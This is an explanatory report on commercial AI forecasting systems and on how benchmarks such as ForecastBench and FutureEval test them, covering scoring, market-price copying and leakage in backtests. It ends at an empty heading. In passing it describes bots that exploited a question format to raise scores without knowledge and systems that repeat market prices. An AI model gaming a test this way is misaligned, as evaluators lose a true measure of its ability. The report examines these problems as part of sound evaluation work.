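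Mantic, based in London, adapts other companies' leading models to forecasting. Its early investors included the trading firm DRW, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). Microsoft's venture fund and the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab invested later, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). Mantic doesn't name its customers, but it has worked for the British government and gives a large American company scenarios of how regulation in its industry might develop.

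FutureSearch sells forecasts to anyone for a few dollars. It also provides research services to leading AI developers, according to Exa's *How Much Did FutureSearch Raise?*. Lightning Rod Labs trains small models on a client's own material, such as reports, patient records or insurance claims, according to a team member on Product Hunt's *Lightning Rod* page. Clients can run the models on their own computers, which matters when the records are confidential. The company has announced that it is "awardable" for US Defense Department work, meaning it is eligible for contracts but has not necessarily won one.

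Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, is building models to forecast geopolitical and market events. Its backers include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). Principle (2026) sells something closer to strategic analysis. It simulates how a company, its competitors and its regulators might respond to a decision.

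| Company | Investment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | $5.8 million, November 2024 | Exa |
| Mantic | $4 million, announced August 2025 | Tech.eu |
| Mantic | $25 million, September 2026 | CNA |
| Preseen | Undisclosed, July 2026 | Agarwal |
| Principle | $2 million, February 2026 | Principle |
| Sooth Labs | About $50 million sought, April 2026 | Bloomberg |

Some buyers build their own systems, including the hedge fund Bridgewater, which published a technical report, *AIA Forecaster* (2025). The large AI laboratories mainly supply the underlying models, but Google DeepMind and xAI have also entered systems on ForecastBench. Cassi has entered a system that combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to examine their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists all three among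 the strongest entrants.

### What philanthropy buys that customers do not

Mantic's $25 million round was at least two and a half times the total Coefficient Giving had planned to give. Hedge funds and AI laboratories also pay for accuracy, so a donor who funds one more general-purpose forecaster probably adds little.

Public tests are a better use of the money. Any company can describe its own product as accurate, so customers need a way to check. Agarwal cites Preseen's results in Metaculus tournaments to argue that the company is better than its rivals, and stresses that other people keep the scores. Every company has reason to want such a test, but also to let someone else pay for it. Grants to Metaculus may also have helped train people who later worked at FutureSearch, a benefit that the argument over decisions leaves out. FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, was previously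 Metaculus's chief technology officer, and several of his colleagues worked there too.

Customers also pay for forecasts that give them an advantage, so the answers often stay private. A fund can profit from predicting next month's oil price slightly better than its competitors. A public estimate of how much screening synthetic DNA orders would reduce pandemic risk could be useful to many governments, but no single buyer would gain enough from it to pay for it. Rosenberg says prediction markets handle such questions badly because they give traders little reason to work on unlikely or distant events and offer no good way to estimate a policy's effects. FRI pays experts and forecasters to answer these questions.

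The case for philanthropy is strongest where better reasoning might cost a company sales. Tests that show a model flatters users, or that its explanations aren't its real reasons, help users but may embarrass the developer. Coefficient Giving included these tests in the sound reasoning branch of its funding call, where it had expected to make fewer grants even before it cut the programme back.

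## How can a forecaster be tested on events still to come?

The cleanest test is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the answers, because the answers then can't be in a model's training data or turn up in a web search. It also stops a company selling AI forecasts from picking past questions on which its system does well. The test is slow, taking a month for a question about next month and ten years for one about 2036. Organisers can also ask only a limited number of questions, so luck affects the rankings.

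### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses automation to get enough questions (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). A program updates a bank of questions every night, uses a language model to filter out poor ones, and drops those that have resolved. At the time of the paper, the bank held 6,435 questions of two kinds.

The program creates *dataset questions* by filling in templates with regularly updated data. For example, it can use a database of political conflicts to create a question about whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Other questions use share prices, economic statistics or Wikipedia tables. Each question can require up to eight forecasts, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

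ForecastBench takes its *market questions* from Polymarket and Manifold, where people bet on events, and from Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collect forecasts. It treats the crowd's current probability on any of these sites as the market price.

Dataset questions mainly test whether a forecaster can look up figures and work out how often something has happened before. Market questions are supposed to need more judgment about one-off events, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the two kinds overlap. For example, one market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data.

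A new round takes place every two weeks. Ten days before the deadline, the program draws 250 questions of each kind. Teams receive them only on the last day, which makes it impractical to answer them by hand. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, scoring begins 14 days later. The results go to three leaderboards:

- The *baseline* leaderboard compares language models without search, other tools or extra training. They don't receive the market price.
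- The *tournament* leaderboard allows any tools or training, and entrants receive the market price from the day the program drew the questions. Dataset and market questions count equally.
- The *preliminary* leaderboard gives early results on dataset questions alone. A system joins it once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it submits its forecasts.

New systems appear on the tournament leaderboard only after 50 days, because Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that scores take about that long to become reliable. OpenAI's GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025, so it could not appear until 20 October. A ranking after 50 days depends on questions that resolved within that time, so it is weak evidence of how well a system forecasts events a year away.

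### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A system that enters in 2026 can't be tested fairly on questions from 2024, because the answers are now public. ForecastBench therefore estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that estimate from the forecaster's Brier score. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty from the scores of forecasters who answered questions in more than one round.

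Suppose Anna forecasts only in 2024, Carla only in 2026, and Ben in both years. Their average Brier scores are:

| Forecaster | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.10 | – |
| Ben | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Carla | – | 0.17 |

Anna's large lead over Carla seems to come mostly from having easier questions. Ben's score was 0.06 worse in 2026, which suggests that the later questions were harder by that amount. Anna would then have scored about 0.16 on them, only 0.01 better than Carla. ForecastBench makes the same kind of comparison with many forecasters and questions at once, using a statistical model that estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty.

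The method assumes that Ben was equally good in both years. If Ben is a language model whose knowledge has become out of date, that explains part of his decline. If that part is 0.02, the later questions were only 0.04 harder, and Anna's real lead over Carla is 0.03. Outdated models therefore make newcomers look too good. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, the benchmark limits this effect by leaving models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

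For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day of the deadline. For example, a group of superforecasters who took part in July 2024 averaged 0.083 on the 57 market questions that have since resolved, while the market averaged 0.100. Their adjusted score is 0.083 − 0.100 = −0.017, and a negative score means they did better than the market.

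In the institute's simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on ordinary Brier scores. But simulations can't show whether the assumptions hold for real forecasters. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so any comparison between them depends entirely on other models that link the rounds.

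Comparing published scores over time can also be misleading. ForecastBench now reports a *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. To calculate it for market questions, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all resolved questions back to the adjusted score. As harder questions resolved, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts.

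### FutureEval

Metaculus relies more on people for its test, FutureEval. Its staff write some of the questions for the test and take others from its main website. In spring 2026, 56% of the questions were yes-or-no, 31% were numeric and 13% were multiple choice, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. On a numeric question, such as the average price of petrol in April, a forecaster spreads probability over the range of possible answers.

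Forecasters can sometimes raise their scores on numeric questions by exploiting the format. One question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, which has to be a whole number. Some bots put all their probability on whole numbers and none on the values between them. This raised their scores without showing any knowledge of aircraft, and people using the website couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that allows only whole numbers.

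One of FutureEval's three parts compares language models by giving them the same prompt. Metaculus runs a bot on each model, gives it a summary of the news, and asks how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. Each bot usually answers five times and combines the results. The prompt has changed little since 2024, so differences in score should mostly reflect the models, though the prompt may suit some models better than others. Metaculus calculates a skill score by comparing pairs of models on the same questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o set at zero. It counts only the first year of a model's forecasts, since models tend to do worse as their knowledge becomes outdated.

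Another part is a series of tournaments in which developers enter their own bots. The main one runs three times a year with $50,000 in prizes. In spring 2026, a new question appeared every two hours and stayed open for 90 minutes, which made it hard to answer them all by hand. Developers who want quicker feedback can enter MiniBench, a two-week contest with $1,000 in prizes and about 60 questions that are created and resolved automatically (Metaculus, 2026).

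The remaining part compares bots with people. Ten Pro forecasters answer about 100 of the tournament's questions. They have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another. The bots answer in the last 90 minutes of that period, so both sides can see almost the same news. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

Metaculus then combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. For a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, which one wild answer hardly affects. For multiple choice, Metaculus takes the median for each option and adjusts the results to add up to 100%. For numeric questions it averages the members' distributions. The *head-to-head score* of the bot team is

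100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability),

where both probabilities are those given to the actual outcome. If the bots say 60% and the Pros say 75%, the bots score −22 if the event happens. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(40 ÷ 25), or +47. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

Metaculus chooses the bot team using only questions that the Pros did not answer. If it chose the bots that did best on the Pros' questions, it would be selecting partly for good luck on the same questions it uses to compare the bots with the Pros.

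### How many questions are enough?

In spring 2026 the bot team averaged −1.25 against the Pros over 99 questions. Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the data are compatible with a modest lead for either side. The interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average, which implies a standard error of about 1.8. Multiplying this by √99 shows how noisy the scores on individual questions are, with a standard deviation of about 18 points.

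If *d* is the true average difference between two teams, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

*n* = (2.8 × 18 ÷ *d*)².

This gives about 100 questions for a difference of 5 points and over 1,600 for a difference of 1.25 points. With 100 Pro questions in each of three tournaments a year, collecting 1,600 would take more than five years, and by then the bots and their underlying models would have changed completely. Halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed, so a test that easily separates good forecasters from mediocre ones may have too few questions to rank the best.

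Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the questions as independent. Five questions about the same war may all depend on whether a ceasefire holds, and would then provide little more evidence than one. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight in its bot rankings for this reason. Automatic generation makes it easier to produce many questions, but the human forecasts in ForecastBench still cover only 57 resolved market questions. Those 57 count as much towards the superforecasters' overall score as their 521 dataset questions.

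Luck matters more when there are many entrants. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots. The confidence intervals for the top ten were about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of roughly 2.2. If all 173 bots were equally skilled and their luck was independent, the best of them would typically finish about 2.7 standard errors, or 6 points, above the average. The winner averaged 18.9 on a scale where zero is the average, so it was almost certainly better than most of the field. But the top ten averaged between 13.2 and 18.9, and luck could easily explain their order.

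Metaculus reduces the role of luck by ranking bots on their total score rather than their average. Otherwise a bot could win by getting lucky on a few questions. FutureSearch's bot had an average good enough for the top five but came 41st because it answered only 51 questions. The disadvantage is that the ranking also depends on how reliably a bot answers questions. One of Preseen's bots averaged 18.3 and came fifth, behind Mantic's bot, which averaged 16.0 but answered more questions.

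### Copying the market

Entrants on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard receive the market price with each market question. Market prices are usually accurate, so a system can do well by repeating them. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. ForecastBench's original design also encouraged copying, because it scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by how close they were to the crowd's latest forecast.

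A forecast copied from a market price is of little use to anyone who can look up the price. It also doesn't show how well the system would do on a question that has no market, such as the effect of a law a minister is considering.

ForecastBench's organisers run their own models on the same questions with and without the price, so the price's effect can be measured. Dominus calculates that these models had a median Brier Index of 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so most of the models would have done better by copying it. A program that did only this would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 entries on the tournament leaderboard in August 2026.

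Dominus also tested whether anyone had reliably beaten the market. Of the 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. Even if all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would seem to beat it by luck. After a correction for this, none did significantly better.

Two entrants came close. Cassi's system had an average Brier score 0.022 lower than the market's, and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.017 lower. Without the correction, both results would be significant. Dominus argues that the uncorrected results are fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the organisers had always intended as a benchmark, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out for doing well on the same leaderboard.

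ForecastBench gives entrants a price from ten days before the deadline but measures difficulty with the price on the day of the deadline. The later price is more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so an entrant could improve on the price it received and still fail the test. The test was therefore harder than Dominus suggests in saying that no entrant demonstrably beat the price it "was shown". The later price is still a reasonable standard for systems that can search the web, because they could look it up.

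The correction also makes it hard to detect a real advantage. If only one entrant beat the market, its result would count as significant only if luck alone would produce it less than once in 10,000 tries. Half of the market questions are also priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. The analysis is good evidence that most entrants do worse than the market, but it doesn't show that the best have no advantage.

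The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published a reply. Dominus acknowledges that the institute has already disclosed the main effects, and mostly objects to how other people use the scores. Dominus proposes that the leaderboard show the score a forecaster would get by copying the price, so that readers can see who did better. The baseline leaderboard avoids the problem by withholding the price, but the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

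A forecaster can also score worse than the market and still add information to it. Suppose the market gives 50% to each of 100 questions. A forecaster gives 100% to 50 of them, and 35 of those turn out "yes". The forecaster gives 0% to the other 50, and 15 of those turn out "yes". The forecaster's Brier score is 0.30, worse than the market's 0.25. But someone who noticed the overconfidence could change the 100% forecasts to 70% and the 0% forecasts to 30%, and would score 0.21.

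Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, measured how much adding a forecast to the market price improves predictions over the price alone. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the organisers' runs of leading language models improved predictions by about 0.001 on the log-score scale, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters improved them by about 0.09. On Metaculus's scale, which multiplies log scores by 100, these are gains of about 0.1 and 9 points.

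The human figure comes from only 23 superforecasters in one round. The study is an unreviewed preprint, and Vaticinus develops forecasting systems itself. Systems from outside teams that did their own research seemed to contribute somewhat more than the standard models, but Vaticinus treats this only as a hypothesis.

Vaticinus reports that Prophet Arena, another live test, measures each model's advantage over the market price and gives less weight to questions that the market has nearly settled. It does this with a statistical method that estimates how well each question separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Merely subtracting the market's score would not change the ranking if everyone answers the same questions, because all their scores would change by the same amount.

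Organisers can also write questions that no market covers, as Metaculus does for part of FutureEval. This makes copying market prices harder, although a bot that can search the web may still find a price for a similar event.

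## Can an AI forecaster be tested without waiting for the future?

In a *backtest*, a system forecasts events that have already happened, using only information from before they happened. FutureSearch gives the example of a question its bot faced in a live tournament, about the level of norovirus in US wastewater on 1 August 2026. The forecast could not be scored until August, and a developer who had changed the bot's prompt in the meantime could not go back and try the old one on the same news. In a backtest, the developer can run both prompts on the same questions immediately, whereas a human forecaster could not repeat a question this way.

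A backtest can also include thousands of questions at once, which reduces the role of luck. But adding questions doesn't fix *leakage*, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the system, and it makes the resulting wrong estimate more precise. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways leakage happens. They argue that it could have produced the results, which makes them hard to trust, but they don't claim to prove that it produced any particular one.

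### Models that already know the answer

A language model trained on text from 2025 has probably read who won the American election of 2024. The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. The earliest training cutoff among the models came after 201 of the questions had resolved, and the other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups, since human forecasters found them almost equally hard (Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243).

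The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. The remaining advantage was 0.064 on the Brier scale for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length. Even the smaller figure is almost four times the 0.017 by which superforecasters beat the market price on ForecastBench.

On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On later questions, which neither model's training data covered, their scores were similar.

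Reading a model's reasoning sometimes reveals that it remembers the outcome, but not reliably. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications, which it was supposed to know nothing about. But in the models trained to reason, 98.8% of the explanations contained no such slip, and those models still had the larger advantage. The 2026 paper *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* describes a stricter approach, in which software checks the date of each claim and builds the answer only from claims that pass. That would have blocked the NATO answer, though a remembered outcome could still influence which permissible claims the model offers.

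A faint memory is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leaked information moves an honest forecast *h* some fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome *o*. The error shrinks from *h* − *o* to (1 − *w*)(*h* − *o*), so the Brier score falls by the fraction

1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*).

If a model forecasts 40% without remembering the outcome and the event happens, its score is 0.36. If a memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the answer.

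To test the effect of leaked outcomes, researchers trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that included news-style articles about forecasting questions. The text was the same for both, except that only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. A single article with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and sixteen improved it by about 0.04. With 64 articles per question, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. Leakage therefore helps most on surprising events, where people most want to know whether a forecaster has skill.

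### When does a model's knowledge end?

Developers can avoid this by using only questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, provided they know when that was. AI companies publish *knowledge cutoffs* to warn users about outdated answers, but these dates don't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They don't treat this as proof that the model had seen later data, because October newspapers had discussed a possible meeting and the model could have guessed the day. Companies may also give a model later information by training it on user preferences collected after the main data, or by adding recent facts to its standing instructions.

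A model's release date is a safer limit than its training cutoff. But a model released last month can then be tested only on questions from the past month, all of them short-range. The gap between cutoff and release has also been shrinking, so this stricter limit leaves the fewest questions for testing new models.

Many researchers look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on questions from before its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, and four still did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The outcomes couldn't have been in the models' training data, but that data was more informative about the situation shortly after training ended than about the situation a year later.

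Researchers need an outside comparison, such as a similar model with a different cutoff, to tell whether a model remembers outcomes or forecasts well because its knowledge is recent. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that earlier GPT models had made in real time. GPT-5.5's relative performance worsened abruptly by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage before that date. They found no significant sign of leakage in four leading models that they compared with models from other companies, but those tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

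A model's knowledge also becomes outdated, which matters for anyone who keeps using the same model. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) generated 31,510 questions from news articles published between 2020 and 2024 for a benchmark called Daily Oracle. Over that period, the average accuracy of the models they tested fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, about the same as guessing, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on questions with four options. Part of the decline is because the models remember fewer of the later outcomes. GPT-4's accuracy on the four-option questions fell by about 4% a year before its knowledge cutoff and 19% a year after it.

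But accuracy also declined when the models received recent news articles, and for most models it declined even when they received the article containing the answer. Outdated knowledge apparently makes new text harder for a model to use. The true-or-false figures somewhat overstate the decline, because two of the models often refused to answer and the researchers counted refusals as mistakes. All the models are now old, so the rate of decline may not apply to current ones. Still, a company that keeps using the same model shouldn't expect it to stay as accurate as it was in the backtest.

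### Search results from the future

Most forecasting systems search the web, so testing them on past questions requires hiding information published after each question opened. Search engines' date filters don't do this reliably. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For 41% of the questions, Google returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer, even with the filter set to the day the question opened. DuckDuckGo did so for 55%.

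One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter returned a missile database first published in 2017, which its editors had kept updating through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose only leak was a sidebar link to a story about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by omission. For example, if a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war, a forecaster can infer that there was none by 2024.

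The team then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, the same as with no pages, and 0.11 with only the pages that leaked seriously. This gap is close to an upper limit on the effect of leaks, because the team chose questions with a known leak and a real system would retrieve the leaking pages along with many clean ones.

Removing the bad pages doesn't fully solve the problem, because today's search engine also ranks the old pages that remain. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute. That result would give an AI a strong hint about the Covid-19 pandemic if it were being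 tested on a 2018 question about risks to the world economy.

### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A developer running a backtest in 2025 might include the question, since its answer was known by then. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". A system that knew the date of the test could infer the answer without any medical information. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another. Developers can avoid the problem by including only questions that were certain to be resolved by the test date, whatever the answer.

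Questions written from old news have a different flaw, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One Daily Oracle question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from the dataset and gave it no news. It chose the right option on up to 80% of the four-option questions, where random guessing would get 25%.

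This makes Daily Oracle a poor measure of forecasting ability. The finding that accuracy declines over time is less affected, because clues that stay equally strong from year to year would raise scores in every year without creating a downward trend.

A backtest can also mislead without any leak. Many questions about 2025 depended on who had won the 2024 presidential election. A system forecasting from September 2024 that treated one candidate's victory as certain would have had about an even chance of scoring extremely well, while a calibrated system would have scored well either way. If developers test many versions and keep the best, they may keep one that happened to guess the winner. Testing on several separate periods, with different starting dates, makes this less likely.

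### The FiveThirtyNine claim

In *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (2024), Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, claimed that their system FiveThirtyNine forecast better than a crowd of people. They tested it on 177 past questions from Metaculus, and its Brier score was 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The score improved to 0.0934 after they *recalibrated* the forecasts, adjusting all the probabilities by a fixed formula to correct a general tendency such as excessive caution.

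The margin of 0.0018 is so small that a single question could account for it. Over 177 questions it adds up to about 0.32. If the crowd's forecast is 40%, the system's is 80% and the event happens, the system gains 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers recalibrated the system's forecasts but not the crowd's. Recalibration is a legitimate part of a forecasting system, but a system claimed to beat human judgment should still do so when the human forecasts get the same correction.

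Danny Halawi, who had helped build an earlier forecasting system, reported in September 2024 that the result did not hold on a different set of questions. He also questioned the training cutoff of the underlying model, GPT-4o. FiveThirtyNine also used date-restricted search, with a second filter for articles that obviously contained later information, so outcomes could have leaked in through either the model's training data or the search results. Halawi's informal report doesn't show which of these happened, if either did. Luck could also explain the original result, because the margin was so small.

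### Rebuilding the old web

A safer method is to save web pages before the events and let systems search only those. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced FutureSearch's benchmark of the same name, which uses this method to test "pastcasting". FutureSearch's leaderboard for the third edition lists 2,386 questions, although another of its pages gives 1,907. Saved pages can't change, but earlier editions still used Google's live results to decide the order in which systems saw them, so the "wuhan" problem remained. FutureSearch also has to save the pages while the questions are still open, so it must plan each new edition in advance.

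Wang, Wang and Deng's *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) avoids both difficulties with a test called FABench. The test draws on about 20 million news pages that a general web archive captured before 1 July 2026, and ranks them using only information from before that date. It adds live search results to reach pages the archive missed, but a language model first checks each page for later information, without access to the question or the answer. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a rival filter that is given the answer. That filter once withheld a legitimate prediction about award nominations because the prediction had turned out to be right.

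FABench's reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful second review of 3,087 pages found only 14 that had wrongly passed. The models that read the most pages gained the most from searching, which leakage would also produce. But searching helped all eight models even when they could use only the archive, so leaks in the live results can't be the whole explanation. A weaker point of the test is that most of the models came out after 1 July and so might remember some outcomes. Without search, the best of them did little better than always saying 50%, which rules out extensive memory of the outcomes but not faint memory.

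A low leakage rate per page isn't enough to show that a test is clean, because a system may read many pages for each question. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 search results (1.37%) still contained later facts after filtering. If a system reads 50 results for a question and leaks occur independently, it has about a 50% chance (1 − 0.9863⁵⁰) of seeing at least one. The share of compromised forecasts is probably lower, because many leaked facts won't reveal the answer and leaks are likely to cluster on a few questions.

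Researchers can also use saved news to test how systems revise their forecasts as events develop, which a single forecast can't show. *FutureSim* (2026) does this by replaying articles from January to March 2026 day by day.

Backtests are most useful for comparing two versions of the same system, because a leak that helps both equally won't change which one scores better. The comparison fails if one version searches more and so finds more leaks. Claims about how a system compares with people also need a live test with enough questions to detect a difference. Bridgewater followed its backtest of the AIA Forecaster with 64 live questions, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

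### Checks that need no outcomes

Some of an AI forecaster's mistakes can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a ceasefire will hold until December and a 50% chance that it won't. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. If the system were willing to bet at its own odds, a trader could sell it a ticket for each outcome, at 60 and 50 cents, with the winning ticket paying $1. The trader would collect $1.10, pay out $1 and keep 10 cents whatever happened. If the probabilities added up to 90%, the trader would buy both tickets instead.

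*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses such guaranteed profits, known as *arbitrage*, to measure how far a set of forecasts contradicts itself. Many other checks are possible. For example, a ceasefire and an election together can't be more likely than the ceasefire alone, and an event can't be more likely by June than by December. Researchers can apply these checks to questions that won't resolve for decades. The system that gave a 7% chance of halving respiratory infections by 2040 should give no more than 7% for halving them by 2035.

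Inconsistent forecasts can always be improved, but often not by much. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that a ceasefire will hold and a 50% chance that it won't. Changing these to 55% and 45% improves the average Brier score by 0.0025 whatever happens. In general, the guaranteed improvement is *e*²/4, where *e* is the difference between the sum of the two probabilities and 100%. If the true chance that the ceasefire will hold is 80%, the expected Brier score for the consistent forecast of 55% is still 0.0625 worse than for a forecast of 80%. That is 25 times the improvement from removing the inconsistency.

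A system can also be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. It could give every ceasefire a 90% chance of holding and a 10% chance of failing, and pass this check however many collapsed. Passing means even less once developers aim for it, since software can get one probability from the model and subtract it from 100% to produce the other. The 2024 paper describes a more general algorithm that adjusts contradictory forecasts until they fit together. That removes some avoidable error, but the checks then reveal less about the judgment behind the forecasts.

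## Do AI systems now forecast as well as the best people?

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now do about as well as teams of top human forecasters. They may be ahead on questions that mostly require looking up data. Live tests can't yet rule out a small human lead on the rest, but that lead was large as recently as mid-2025.

### The bot team against the Pros

The cleanest comparison is Metaculus's contest between its team of ten Pros and a team of the ten best bots. A negative head-to-head score means the Pros did better.

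| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The first five rows come from Metaculus. The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the interval beside it follows from his p-value of 0.935. The bots would score −20 if they gave 49% to an outcome that the Pros gave 60%, and −1.25 if they gave it 59.3%.

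For the first year the bots showed no sign of catching up. Metaculus points out that a constant gap of about 15 points would have fitted all four results. The jump of almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The standard deviation of scores on individual questions also fell from about 42 points to 18, which suggests that the bots were making fewer wild errors and mostly giving forecasts close to the Pros'.

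In spring the Pros still did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots led by 3.5 points on numeric questions. The Pros led on both yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, by about 2.8 points combined. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small samples, but some of the bots' advantage on numeric questions may come from how easily software can shape a probability distribution.

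The individual rankings look better for people. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The Pros' scores aren't really individual, though, because Pros can see and discuss one another's forecasts, while each bot works alone. The ranking also uses total score, so one of Preseen's bots, which answered only 71 of the 99 questions, came 15th despite a higher average than six of the Pros.

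Someone who buys a single system gets worse forecasts than the bot team produces. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team in spring. Adding weak bots doesn't help either, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1.

### Why a missing difference is not a draw

A test with five questions would rarely show a significant difference between a superforecaster and someone who guesses. When a test shows no significant difference, the two forecasters may be equally good, or the test may have been too small. Metaculus itself cautions against reading the spring result as a tie.

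To support a claim of equality, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. If Metaculus had chosen a limit of 5 points, the spring result would have narrowly passed, but it would have failed with a limit of 3 because a Pro lead of 4 points remains plausible.

The summer score is closer to zero but weaker evidence of equality, because its interval is almost twice as wide and extends beyond 5 points on both sides. Its p-value is high partly because the estimate is noisy. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a Pro lead of about 1 point, with an interval from 4.1 points in the Pros' favour to 2.1 in the bots' favour. This assumes that both seasons measured the same thing, although the bots and questions changed between them.

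### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

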